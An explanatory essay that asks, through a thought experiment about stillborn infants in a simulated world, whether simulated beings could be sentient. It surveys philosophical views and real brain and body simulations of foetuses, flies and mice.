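# Could the inhabitants of a simulated world be sentient? Simulated gestation, behaviour and experience

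## The question and the case of the stillborn simulated infants

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a being that exists only inside a computer simulation could feel anything. Some think that a detailed enough simulation of a person would have experiences for the same reasons that people do. Others think that it could reproduce all of a person's outward behaviour, including crying, without anyone feeling sad. The disagreement is older than computers. Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine the size of a mill, and argued that someone inside it would find parts pushing on other parts and nothing like a perception. Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, read this as an early denial that the right organisation is enough for consciousness.

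In one thought experiment, a computer simulates a world in fine detail, with towns, weather, and people who have jobs and families. Some of the women become pregnant. Their foetuses grow at the normal rate and start to kick after some months, and the parents put a hand on the belly and argue about names. Every infant is stillborn. The parents weep and hold funerals, and the doctors look for a cause. The people running the computer can look up any number in its memory, but they still can't tell whether the infants or their parents were ever sentient.

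Nobody has built such a world. The case is hard to describe neutrally, because words like "weep" and "grieve" suggest that the inhabitants are sentient. Here those words describe only what the simulated bodies do, and it is an open question whether the inhabitants also experience anything.

### Three questions in one

By the rules of the simulated world, the infants' bodies failed to live. A newborn's heart should go on beating and its lungs should fill, and in these infants that doesn't happen. From outside the simulation, there was never a body that could live or die, only a computer's record of one. Both descriptions are about hearts and lungs, and neither bears directly on whether the infants felt anything.

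It would be hard to tell whether the foetuses felt anything before they died even if they had been biological, and the same uncertainty would apply to a flawless simulation of pregnancy. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, list infants, foetuses and AI among the systems for which a test of consciousness would be a key development. They also cite a review that counted over 200 distinct approaches to explaining consciousness.

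The grieving parents are a clearer test than the infants of whether a simulated being can feel anything. They are adults with fully grown brains, and they talk about their loss. Nobody seriously doubts that ordinary adults in that position feel grief, so if the simulated parents feel nothing, the reason must have to do with their being simulated. A simulated foetus might feel nothing because no foetus at that stage does, so the infants could lack feeling even if the parents have it.

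### The terms

*Phenomenal consciousness*, or experience, means that there is "something it is like" to be in a state, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as standard examples. In the case of the stillborn simulated infants, the question is whether a simulated mother experiences anything when she hears the doctor's news.

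*Sentience* is the capacity for felt experience, especially pleasant or unpleasant experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the word in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because some researchers use it for mere responsiveness. The foetuses are responsive, since they kick when somebody prods the belly, but for this case they count as sentient only if they can feel something, such as discomfort at the prod.

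A *simulation* is a process whose states people use to represent the states of another system and track its changes. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give the example of a simulated brain, in which an observer reads stored numbers as the voltages of nerve cells or the strengths of their connections. The foetal heart rate in the case is also a stored number, which a rule updates roughly as a real heart rate would change. Silby, in *The Simulated Universe*, describes such a world from outside as only hardware and numbers. He then describes the creatures inside as admiring sunsets and enjoying the smell of cut grass, which assumes that they have experiences, the point in dispute.

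*Instantiation* means actually having a property, as opposed to representing it. The computer represents an infant that weighs three kilograms, but nothing in the machine gains three kilograms. A simulation does instantiate some of the properties it represents. If a simulated father adds up the cost of the funeral, the machine really does the addition, and the total is correct. Much of the dispute is about whether grief is more like weight, which the computer only represents, or addition, which it actually performs.

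*Grain* is the level of detail at which someone describes or simulates a system. A programmer could produce the foetus's kicks by simulating the molecules in its muscles, by simulating its nerve cells, or by writing a single rule that moves the mother's belly at irregular intervals from the fifth month. The movement under the mother's hand would be much the same in each case.

### Inhabitants and visitors

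The philosopher David Chalmers, whose book *Reality+* (2022) supplied the text of Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, divides the people in a simulation into two kinds. A "biosim", or more plainly a *visitor*, has a biological brain outside the simulation. Neo in the film *The Matrix* is a visitor, because his brain is in a pod while the simulation feeds his senses and responds to his movements. A "pure sim", or more plainly an *inhabitant*, has a brain that is part of the simulation, like Agent Smith in the same film. A single simulation can contain both.

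If one of the mothers is a visitor, her body lies in a laboratory, and the simulation supplies the sight of the scan and the feeling of the kicks. Her grief is as certain as anybody's, because she has an ordinary human brain. But her foetus has no brain outside the program. It is an inhabitant like all the others, and her grief is no evidence about what it felt.

Chalmers avoids the problem of consciousness by considering visitors to a simulation, whose brains are biological and presumably conscious. Without first deciding whether a simulation can feel, which he calls a harder question than the rest, he can ask whether anyone could prove they aren't in one. This approach doesn't work for the case of the stillborn infants, because the parents and infants are all inhabitants rather than visitors.

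### Four views about experience

Physicalism is the view that everything about a person, including experience, is physical or follows from the physical facts. A computer is as physical as a brain, so a physicalist can either accept or deny that the simulated parents are sentient.

Dualists hold that experience is something over and above the physical facts, but simulated people could still have it. Campero and colleagues, citing Chalmers, point out that a law of nature might attach experience to the right computational organisation. The parents would then grieve, even though their grief was something more than computation.

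Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. On this view, grief is whatever state the doctor's news causes that in turn leads to weeping, sleeplessness and the wish that things had gone otherwise. *Computational* functionalists go further and hold that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness.

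Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on causal powers or processes that living things have and a program alone does not supply. In Seth's version, only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not require life to be carbon-based. The simulated parents have a metabolism only in the sense that the computer keeps track of one.

Some of these four views are compatible, since a physicalist could also be a functionalist or a biological naturalist. Most of the argument about simulated beings is between functionalists and biological naturalists. Loginov and colleagues say the two sides differ over the *substrate*, the physical material and hardware in which a process takes place. Computational functionalists think consciousness is independent of it, and biological naturalists deny this. Loginov and colleagues credit Seth with an intermediate view, "substrate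 flexibility", on which consciousness could occur in several materials but not all.

### What Bostrom's simulation argument assumes

In the best-known piece of writing about simulated people, *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at the human level survive long enough to be able to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors; almost none of those that survive want to; or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. Because the third possibility involves simulated people who have experiences, the argument might seem to show that such experiences are possible.

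The arithmetic shows why this doesn't follow. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that reach the advanced stage, *N* the average number of ancestor-simulations that an advanced civilisation runs, and *H* the average number of people who live in a civilisation before that stage. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who are simulated is then

*f N H* / (*f N H* + *H*), which simplifies to *f N* / (*f N* + 1).

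If one civilisation in a hundred becomes able to run simulations and each of those runs a million, *f N* is 10,000 and the fraction is above 99.99 per cent. But the formula counts people with experiences. If the simulated people have none, the term *f N H* is zero, and so is the fraction, however many simulations those civilisations run.

Bostrom openly assumes that minds can run on different substrates, an idea he calls "not entirely uncontroversial". He needs only that experience would arise if a computer replicated the structure of a human brain's computational processes in fine detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He doesn't need this to be a necessary truth, or a program to be conscious merely because it behaves like a human. He supposes that chemicals acting at a smaller scale affect experience only through their influence on the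 computation. A biological naturalist would reject that last step. Bostrom's support for the whole position is that it is "quite widely accepted", which is a claim about what philosophers believe.

His engineering estimates also don't show whether a simulated brain would feel anything. He estimates that running one human brain would take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and that the whole mental history of humankind would take 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations in total. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform roughly 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, so if those figures are right, it would have enough computing power to run the simulation.

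Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, treats the assumption as a matter of probability. His list of "sim blockers", conditions that would block the argument's conclusion, includes the impossibility of conscious humanlike sims. He favours functionalism but grants that biological views are serious possibilities. He then imagines a doubter who gives a 10 per cent chance that such sims are possible and a 10 per cent chance that somebody creates many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, which Chalmers thinks is enough to take the idea seriously. Even if he is right, the calculation takes the possibility of simulated feeling as a premise, so citing it to show that the bereaved parents feel their loss would be circular.

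### Four ways to get the birth without the feeling

Kanai and Ma argue that calling a brain a simulation does not by itself show whether it is conscious, and that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must explain what it lacks. If the pregnancies and stillbirths look right in every respect the simulated doctors could check, but nobody in that world feels anything, what is missing?

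The programmers may have simulated too little detail, in which case adding more would solve the problem. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, notes that a simulation needs only enough detail to seem real to the observers inside it, and that the computer can fill in the rest when somebody looks. A foetus that nobody is scanning could then consist of a bulge, a heartbeat and scheduled kicks, with no nervous system behind them. In the 2003 paper Bostrom considers "shadow-people", whom the computer simulates just well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing odd, although he doubts that anything could behave indistinguishably from a human and lack experience, like the "zombies" of philosophy. The missing detail could affect only some inhabitants, so that sentient parents mourn infants who were never simulated fully enough to be sentient.

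Another possibility is that the simulation has all the detail but the machine isn't really carrying out the computation. It might be playing back a stored record of an earlier run, with the same infants stillborn on the same days. Kanai and Ma hold that a physical system implements a computation only if its states would also have changed in the right way given other inputs, so matching one recorded run isn't enough. If a midwife in the playback had tried something different, the record would have continued unchanged. The remedy in this case is to run the program on a machine whose own physical states carry out the computation.

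If computation can't produce feeling, better programming won't make a simulated infant sentient. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program only manipulates symbols according to rules, and that doing this, however skilfully, isn't the same as understanding what the symbols mean. Seth doubts for a different reason. Some of what brains do, such as processes that depend on continuous electromagnetic fields or very fine timing, may not be the step-by-step symbol handling that digital computers do. A computer could approximate those processes without performing them. If either doubt is right about feeling, it applies to the simulated parents as much as to the infants.

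The remaining possibility is that the substrate lacks something that experience needs. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that felt experience depends on electrical oscillations in neurons, which involve ions moving across cell membranes. A computer can track such oscillations without having them. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, reach a similar conclusion from integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's own irreducible physical cause-effect structure. They deny that a computer simulation of the relevant part of a human brain would be conscious, even if it included the biophysics of the neurons and synapses, because the simulated brain's causal powers would be only virtual. Chalmers replies to Godfrey-Smith that the parts of a computer really do affect one another, in real patterns of oscillation, and that they disagree over which level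 of abstraction matters. If the substrate is the problem, the remedy is to change the hardware. The same program, with the same simulated pregnancies and funerals, might leave everyone without feeling on one machine but not on another, though a strict biological naturalist would require the second machine to be alive.

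## What a simulation of gestation computes and what it leaves out

The simulated infants might lack feeling because the program tracks too little detail about them. To build such a simulation, programmers first choose variables, which are numbers that stand for something in the system, such as the foetus's weight or the voltage across the membrane of one nerve cell. They give each variable a starting value and write an update rule, which calculates the values a fraction of a second later from the current ones. The computer applies this rule repeatedly. Finally, somebody presents some of the numbers as a graph, a moving picture or an entry in a medical record.

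If the programmers include no variable for the oxygen in the foetus's blood, the simulated foetus can't run short of oxygen. Its face could still turn blue, but only if they wrote a separate rule for its colour.

### One nerve cell, worked by hand

Most of the brain simulations described below use the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which reduces a nerve cell to little more than its voltage. Signals from other cells raise or lower the voltage, and any excess over a resting value gradually leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires a spike, the brief pulse neurons use to signal each other, and the voltage drops back.

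Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues (2016), in *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus*, used such neurons for a simulated foetus at the University of Tokyo. Their neurons rest at −70 millivolts and fire at −50. After a spike, a neuron pauses for 2 milliseconds and restarts from −60. Each step of the simulation covers 1 millisecond, in which an excitatory neuron (one that pushes other neurons towards firing) loses about one-twentieth of its excess over −70. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that a steady input adds 5 millivolts at every step. The update rule is then

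new voltage = old voltage + 5 − (old voltage + 70) / 20.

The neuron starts at rest, and the first step gives −70 + 5 − 0 = −65 millivolts. The second gives −65 + 5 − 0.25 = −60.25. The next three give about −55.74, −51.45 and −47.38. The last is past the threshold, so the neuron fires at 5 milliseconds. It restarts from −60 at 7 milliseconds, climbs through −55.5 and −51.23, and fires again at 10. While the input stays the same, it fires every 5 milliseconds. With an input of only 0.9 millivolts per step, the leak would balance the input at −52, and the neuron would never fire.

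In the foetus model, the input to each neuron varies. It comes from 1,000 excitatory neurons and 1,000 inhibitory ones, which hold the neuron back, and a spike can take up to 20 milliseconds to arrive. But the computer does the same sort of arithmetic for each neuron, a thousand times per simulated second.

The length of the time step is also a choice, and a bad choice can produce spurious behaviour. In *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026), a simulated fruit fly with electric motors in place of muscles seemed to drift sideways at steps of 0.1 milliseconds, but the drift was an artefact of the arithmetic.

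### The Tokyo foetus

The closest real counterpart to the simulated pregnancies is the Tokyo model. Yamada and colleagues built the body from MRI scans of preserved foetal specimens and a CT scan of a replica skeleton, and gave it the size, weight and muscle strength of a foetus at 32 weeks. It has 21 rigid parts, 20 joints, 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors. The muscles contain sensors for proprioception, the sense of where one's own limbs are. Two cameras, each 16 by 16 pixels, can serve as eyes. The body floats in a simulated uterus, an elastic membrane full of fluid that resists its movements.

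To model the brain, the team divided the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into 87,555 small blocks and put 30 neurons in each. This gives 2.6 million neurons with about 2,000 incoming connections each, or 5.3 billion synapses in total. The long-range wiring follows brain scans of 15 premature infants.

The kicks arise from the interaction of the model's spinal cord and body, without being programmed. Each muscle has its own oscillator, a small circuit in the spinal cord whose output rises and falls by itself. Kuniyoshi (2019), in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour*, explains that the team deliberately left out any wiring between the circuits of different muscles. The muscles therefore affect one another only through the body. When one muscle pulls on a bone, the bone moves and stretches other muscles, and sensors in those muscles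 alter the timing of their oscillators. Yamada and colleagues fed in random signals at the start, and the model kept moving without further intervention. Its movements resembled those in studies of real foetuses and infants, for example in how many body parts moved and in the chaotic paths of the limbs.

The cortex played no part in these movements. Kuniyoshi says it only received signals from the body and sent no commands back, because at this age the nerve fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord are still immature. Deleting all 2.6 million cortical neurons would not have changed the kicking. If a simulated mother felt those kicks, she could learn something from them about the spinal oscillators and the skeleton, but not whether the foetus had a brain.

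### Seventeen minutes in the womb

In the main experiment, Yamada and colleagues tested what difference the womb makes to the cortex. They ran the same body and brain in two settings, five times each, with every run lasting 1,000 simulated seconds, or just under 17 minutes. In one setting the foetus floated in the uterus, and in the other it lay on a flat, rigid bed, roughly like a very premature infant.

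Meanwhile, the connections between excitatory neurons changed according to the timing of spikes. If a spike arrived at a neuron shortly before that neuron fired, the connection grew slightly stronger; if it arrived shortly after, slightly weaker. The weakening was a little larger than the strengthening, so connections between neurons that fired at unrelated times slowly faded. Neurons that regularly fired together ended up with stronger connections.

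In the uterus, fluid pressed on a whole limb at once, so signals from the touch sensors on that limb tended to rise and fall together. On the bed, a leg that pushed against the surface also shifted the trunk, so muscle signals from different parts of the body became linked.

The researchers then froze the connections and tested what each part of the cortex responded to. The cortex that had learned in the simulated uterus had more regions that responded to only one body part than the cortex that had learned on the bed. For proprioception, they fed in signals recorded from the whole body, then the signals from each body part separately, and counted the responses that appeared only when several parts were combined. These made up 21.1 per cent of responses after learning in the uterus and 32.0 per cent after learning on the bed. The statistical evidence is modest for this difference (P = 0.031)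 and stronger for the difference in single-part regions (P < 0.001).

In a step a little like birth, the researchers also put each of the two trained cortices into a newborn's body sized for 40 weeks of gestation, laid it on the bed and moved its right arm in view of the cameras. More regions of the uterus-trained cortex than of the other responded specifically to the combination of sight and touch. But the researchers didn't simulate labour or delivery, and they replaced the foetus's body with a bigger one instead of simulating its growth.

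These results concern learning, and they would be just as interesting if the model felt nothing. Yamada and colleagues use "sensorimotor experiences" to mean patterns of signals from muscles and skin, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

The group comes closest to such a claim in Kanazawa's *脳-身体-環境モデルで捉える行動・認知の初期発達*, a set of lecture slides on early development in brain, body and environment models. On the closing slide, Kanazawa suggests that the information structure arising from simple sensing and movement may lead as far as the emergence of consciousness. This is a hope, and it falls well short of calling the existing model conscious.

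### Versions before and after

An older version had a simpler body and a cruder nervous system, but its touch signals could change its movements, which they could not do in the 2016 experiment. Kuniyoshi reports that its limb movements became jerkier and that its hands then touched its face more often, the same order in which these changes appear in human foetuses. Both changes were stronger when the touch sensors were concentrated on the hands, face and feet, as they are in people, than when they were spread evenly.

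The simulated cortex, however, has grown. Kuniyoshi's abstract for a 2019 talk, *A Constructive Study of Emergence and Development of Embodied Cognition*, lists 5.25 million neurons and 24.8 billion synapses for the latest version at that time. Kanazawa's slides describe a 2022 successor, EMFANT ("Embodied Model of Fetus And infaNT").

### What the model leaves out

The model has no heart, lungs, blood or placenta. It doesn't use up oxygen or food, so it can't be starved of either, and no variable represents its death. The simulated foetus could stop moving if somebody switched off its oscillators, but it couldn't be stillborn for any medical reason.

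Yamada and colleagues list other gaps. They left out every brain structure beneath the cortex and the cortex's six-layer structure. The only development they included was change in the strength of connections, so the foetus stays at 32 weeks however long the program runs. The learning experiment covered 1,000 seconds, while a 40-week pregnancy lasts about 24 million.

Kuniyoshi says his simulation leaves out motivation, emotion, genes, the internal organs and the autonomic nervous system, which controls those organs. He thinks emotion is grounded in the body's sense of its own internal organs. If he's right, the simulation lacks the parts that matter most for sentience. He describes building a simulated foetus with organs, an autonomic nervous system and better deep-brain circuits as "extremely challenging and cumbersome".

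### Worms, flies and mice

Other groups have concentrated on the brain and started with smaller animals. They usually begin with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and find meaningful progress towards whole-brain models only in small organisms. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, simulations that combine nerves, body and surroundings reproduce some basic behaviours, but the best recordings of a living worm cover only about half its neurons, which limits how well anyone can check a model. The survey explicitly excludes questions of consciousness.

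A map of the wiring needs a body before it can produce behaviour. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that combine the two, describes one feedback loop between the nervous system and the body, and a second between the body and its surroundings. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems published a video of a simulated fruit fly that appeared to have both loops. The fly finds food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and then eats.

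Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the video. A handful of neurons send signals such as "turn" or "go forward" to separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate how real flies walk. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. They call the visual system's activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

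Muñoz Arias tested how much behaviour the wiring produces by itself, using one connectome from a female fly and one from a male. Both include the nerve cord, which does the job of a spinal cord. With each connectome, sugar on the simulated mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in all five runs. When something pushed a leg joint, the muscles resisted. But neither fly could hold its body up, and both tipped over on six legs. Walking and stable flight required controllers from outside the connectome.

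The useful part of this study is its control experiment, in which Muñoz Arias scrambled the connections at several levels and ran the simulated flies again. The feeding response survived when the connections went to different neurons of the right type but vanished when they went to neurons of the wrong type, so it depends on the wiring between cell types and not on the exact partners. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) is similarly strict. It uses a network of 172,433 fly neurons, fits nothing to the fly's behaviour, and records where the network matches known biology and where it fails.

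Simulations of mammalian brains have advanced mostly in scale. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the model, calls it a "technical milestone". Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes a network on the German supercomputer JUPITER with as many neurons as a human cortex. In the same article, the physicist Thomas Nowotny says that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

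Neither of those models moves a body. *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* (Kuniyoshi, Kuriyama and colleagues, 2023) connects a mouse brain model to a forelimb that pushes and pulls a lever. (The lead author is Yusuke Kuniyoshi, not the Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the foetus model.) The main brain network has 176,465 neurons. A hundred purpose-built pattern generators produce the rhythm of the movement, and a set of formulas replaces the spinal cord.

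| Model | Neurons | Connections | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues | 302 | thousands | Some basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly, Eon Systems | about 140,000 | about 50 million | Feeding, grooming and foraging, with trained controllers for walking |
| Fruit fly, Muñoz Arias | 155,858 (female), 166,700 (male) | 41.8 million, 124 million | Feeding, reflexes and rhythms that depend on the wiring |
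| Human foetus, Yamada and colleagues | 2.6 million | 5.3 billion | Realistic movements and resting brain activity; effects of the womb on learning |
| Mouse cortex, SciTechDaily | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | A working run of a detailed model |
| Network the size of a human cortex, Tangermann | 20 billion | 100 trillion | A supercomputer can hold a network of this size |

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how closely a model resembles an animal. The JUPITER network has over 100,000 times as many neurons as either fly model, but the fly models include bodies and follow the wiring of particular animals.

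### How fine is fine enough?

Even a perfect connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The simplest fly simulations therefore give every neuron the same properties and multiply every connection by the same constant. Eon Systems says its simulated fly also largely lacks hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger. A real fly that has just eaten reacts differently to sugar from a starving one.

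Programmers can simulate in finer detail, but this takes more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second, using models that treat the cell either as a single point or as five connected compartments. Both kinds of model are far too coarse to track individual molecules. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful model needs. The survey argues that researchers can find out by building a model, comparing it with the animal, and adding whatever turns out to be missing.

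Comparing the model with the animal should work for spikes and movements, because researchers can measure them in both. It won't work for feeling in the same way. If leaving out hormones makes a simulated fly walk wrongly, somebody will notice and put them in. But the comparison will never pick up an omission that changes neither behaviour nor the measured activity of neurons, even if it matters for feeling. A simulation of gestation could therefore pass every check its makers thought of and still lack a variable that feeling depends on.

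### Getting the behaviour for less

So far the programmers have been trying to copy what goes on inside the animal. If they only want the pregnancy to look convincing, they can do it with much less computation.

The simplest way to produce behaviour is with a script. The neuron in the worked example fires every 5 milliseconds, and a single line of code that prints "spike" every 5 milliseconds produces the same output without computing a voltage, leak or threshold. A scripted father works the same way on a larger scale. When the doctor gives the news, the program waits two seconds, picks one of forty ways of crying, and sets a flag that stops him from joking for a month.

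Another method is to compute people in detail only when somebody is looking at them. Bostrom suggested that a simulation could fill in details on demand. Merali's *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?* gives an example from the researcher Anders Sandberg. A simulation built to test health spending in Britain might model British patients carefully, while the rest of the universe was "sketched in for color". For a foetus, the program could store only its age, weight and position. When a doctor started a scan, the program would draw a plausible foetus to fit those numbers, then save what the doctor wrote down so that the next scan would agree with it.

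In the third method, engineers record how real animals move, then adjust a network until the simulated body moves the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues give the human example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches the original's behaviour by reproducing the inner causes of that behaviour.

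Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that learned behaviour can be misleading. The Transmitter reports that the team connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained an extra network to turn the activity of the worm's neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The result walked like a fly. Worms don't have legs, so the skill can't have come from the worm's wiring.

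Watching the fly more closely wouldn't have exposed the trick, because if two programs produce the same movements, every measurement of those movements will be the same, however good the instruments are. An observer can learn more by intervening. If the input in the worked example is cut to 0.9 millivolts, the simulated neuron stops firing, while the one-line script still prints "spike". Similarly, an unusual prod to the belly might reveal that a foetus's movements came from a few hours of ultrasound recordings. But each test rules out only the shortcuts that fail it. The programmers could add a rule for prods, and in principle a big enough table of stored responses could pass every test on any finite list.

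People who can look inside the program have a much better chance. Muñoz Arias rebuilt a published simulation in which a fly's connectome appeared to guide it towards a smell, and found that a hand-written rule steered the fly. The whole nervous system supplied that rule with a single number. Similarly, small brain models sometimes behave correctly for the wrong biological reasons, according to Arkhipov, as reported in Rambler's *Ученые воспроизвели кору головного мозга на компьютере*.

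Mineault found that most of the popular demonstrations in which a "fly brain" plays a video game also rest on added training or don't run the full loop from sensing to movement. He states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His evidence about the demonstrations is good, but it doesn't settle whether a network that ran the full loop would feel anything.

The simulated doctors are in a worse position than any of these researchers, because a program that computes only what they observe can supply a suitable result whenever they scan the mother, prod the foetus or examine the body after the birth. The people running the computer can read the code and see whether the program simulated any neurons.

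## What a simulated stillbirth would and would not show

Suppose every simulated infant is stillborn, and the people running the computer read the code and find no shortcuts. As far as they can tell, the program tracks every neuron in every foetus, along with the lungs, the blood and the placenta, and updates them all by the laws of physics. Nobody wrote any rules about minds. Whether this would show that physics wasn't enough, and that the infants died because they had no minds, depends on what effect, if any, a mind has on a body.

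### If a mind acts on the body

Interactionist dualists think that a non-physical mind affects the brain. A simulation of physics alone would leave out those effects, so if they are right, simulated people should behave differently from real people in some way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, René Descartes, the most famous interactionist, thought that if people suddenly lost their minds, their hearts might keep beating, and they might still digest food and breathe in their sleep. They might even walk or sing mindlessly. But he thought that no mere mechanism could use language creatively or respond sensibly to every kind of situation.

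If the simulated people had no minds, Descartes would expect the parents' behaviour to go wrong first. They argue about names and organise funerals, which he thought a mindless body couldn't do. A newborn has to do much less, and he would expect a mindless one to stay alive at least for a while. If the adults talk normally and the infants all die, the pattern is the opposite of what interactionism predicts.

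Later interactionists looked for a place where a mind could act without breaking the laws of physics. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, describe a proposal by the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles. When a signal reaches a synapse, chance partly determines whether the synapse releases its chemical messengers. Eccles suggested that the mind selects among the outcomes that physics allows, without adding any energy. A programmer who didn't believe this would use a random number for each release. The simulated neurons would then fire at plausible rates without a mind to influence them, and one might expect adults to make decisions as if by tossing coins, but it's much less clear why a fetus's heart would stop.

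The separate mind that interactionists believe in could also be part of the software. In *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True* (1990), Chalmers imagines a simulation in which one set of rules runs the environment and a separate program runs the inhabitants' thoughts and decisions. If the inhabitants opened a head, they would find an empty box, and their world's usual physical causation would break down around it. Dualism would be more or less true for them. If the programmers forgot to connect newborns to the thinking program, the newborns would make no decisions, but the environment's rules could still run their hearts and lungs.

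Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, argue that a non-physical mind could not attach itself to the computer instead. They call consciousness "dynamically relevant" if a system's states develop differently with it than without it. Engineers check a chip's design before manufacture and test the chip afterwards to make sure it does exactly what its specification requires. These checks exclude or suppress any deviation, including one that consciousness might cause. So if consciousness does change the course of physical events, nothing that runs on such chips is conscious, and the simulated parents would feel nothing, however convincingly they appeared to grieve.

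Testing does not catch every error, but Kleiner and Ludwig argue that the errors it misses are probably random, whereas the effects of consciousness should be systematic. They allow that consciousness might more easily affect how a quantum computer behaves, if consciousness is related to quantum measurement.

The premise is easier to attack. Kleiner and Ludwig defend it by pointing out that experiments on consciousness rely on reports. If a volunteer presses a button to report seeing something, the press is evidence about her experience only if the experience made a difference to it. They think physicalists can accept this too. But a physicalist can say that seeing is a brain process, and that physics already includes its effects. Kleiner and Ludwig's formal definition requires a conscious system to depart from what the physical theory alone predicts, and on the physicalist's view it never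 does. The argument is therefore a problem for interactionists who hope for sentient simulations, but much less of a problem for functionalists.

### If physics is closed

Most physicalists think that no such departures happen. They accept causal closure, which PhilPapers' *causal closure of the physical* defines as the claim that all physical events are due to physical causes. The article *causal closure principles and emergentism* quotes the philosopher David Papineau's version, "All physical effects have sufficient physical causes." If nerve signals are sufficient to make a father cry, then a program that simulates the nerve signals correctly will also simulate the crying correctly, whatever else is or isn't going on in him.

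Closure is an empirical claim and could be false. In Papineau's account, as summarised in the blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, evidence for it built up over centuries and became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century. Closure also doesn't refute every kind of dualism. *Causal closure principles and emergentism* argues that some dualist views, on which mental properties emerge from physical ones, are consistent with the strongest closure principles that anyone can plausibly defend.

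*Epiphenomenalism* is the view that physical processes cause experience, but experience causes nothing physical. T. H. Huxley, who held this view, called people "conscious automata". The philosopher G. F. Stout objected in 1931 that, if it were true, people would have built the same bridges and made the same speeches in Parliament even if nobody had ever experienced anything, which he found incredible. Epiphenomenalists should expect a complete simulation to produce healthy infants, whose bodies would do the same things whether or not the infants had experiences.

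Functionalists also expect healthy infants, but on their view a complete simulation both behaves and feels.

Panpsychists hold that mind-like properties exist throughout nature, perhaps even in electrons. In one version, which Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) call constitutive panpsychism in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the tiny experiences of particles make up larger ones when the particles are organised in the right way. The electrons in a computer chip would then have tiny experiences, as would those in a brain. But nobody has explained how such experiences combine into a person's, even in a brain, so it's hard to say whether those in a chip running a simulated mother would add up to grief.

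*Russellian monists*, named after Bertrand Russell, start from the observation that physics describes how matter behaves, such as how strongly a mass resists a push, but not what matter is like in itself. They suggest that this inner nature is experience, or something that experience is made from. A simulation copies the behaviour of a foetus's matter, but its only inner nature is that of the chips. That might be the wrong kind for a foetus's experience, or it might work just as well. The simulated body would follow the same equations either way, so both panpsychists and Russellian monists who accept closure should expect the infants to live.

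### Zombies

The people in Stout's world, who build bridges and feel nothing, are what philosophers now call *zombies*. A philosophical zombie in the strict sense is an exact physical copy of a conscious person that has no experience. Few philosophers, if any, believe that zombies exist. They argue about whether zombies are possible, because of a short argument against physicalism that Chalmers developed in the 1990s:

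1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that nobody can rule them out by reasoning alone.
2. Whatever is conceivable in this sense is possible.
3. So zombies are possible.

If there could be a world physically identical to ours with no experience in it, physicalism is false. A picture from the philosopher Saul Kripke helps to explain why. God has just created the whole physical universe, and the question is whether he has to do anything more for there to be consciousness. A physicalist has to say no. But if a physically identical world could lack experience, the answer is yes.

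Daniel Dennett rejected the first step. He thought that people who claim to imagine a zombie haven't imagined it thoroughly enough. In his view consciousness is a huge collection of abilities to handle information, so a being that has all of them isn't missing anything. Daniel Stoljar makes the more modest objection that we probably don't know all the relevant physical facts, so we aren't in a position to conceive of them holding without experience.

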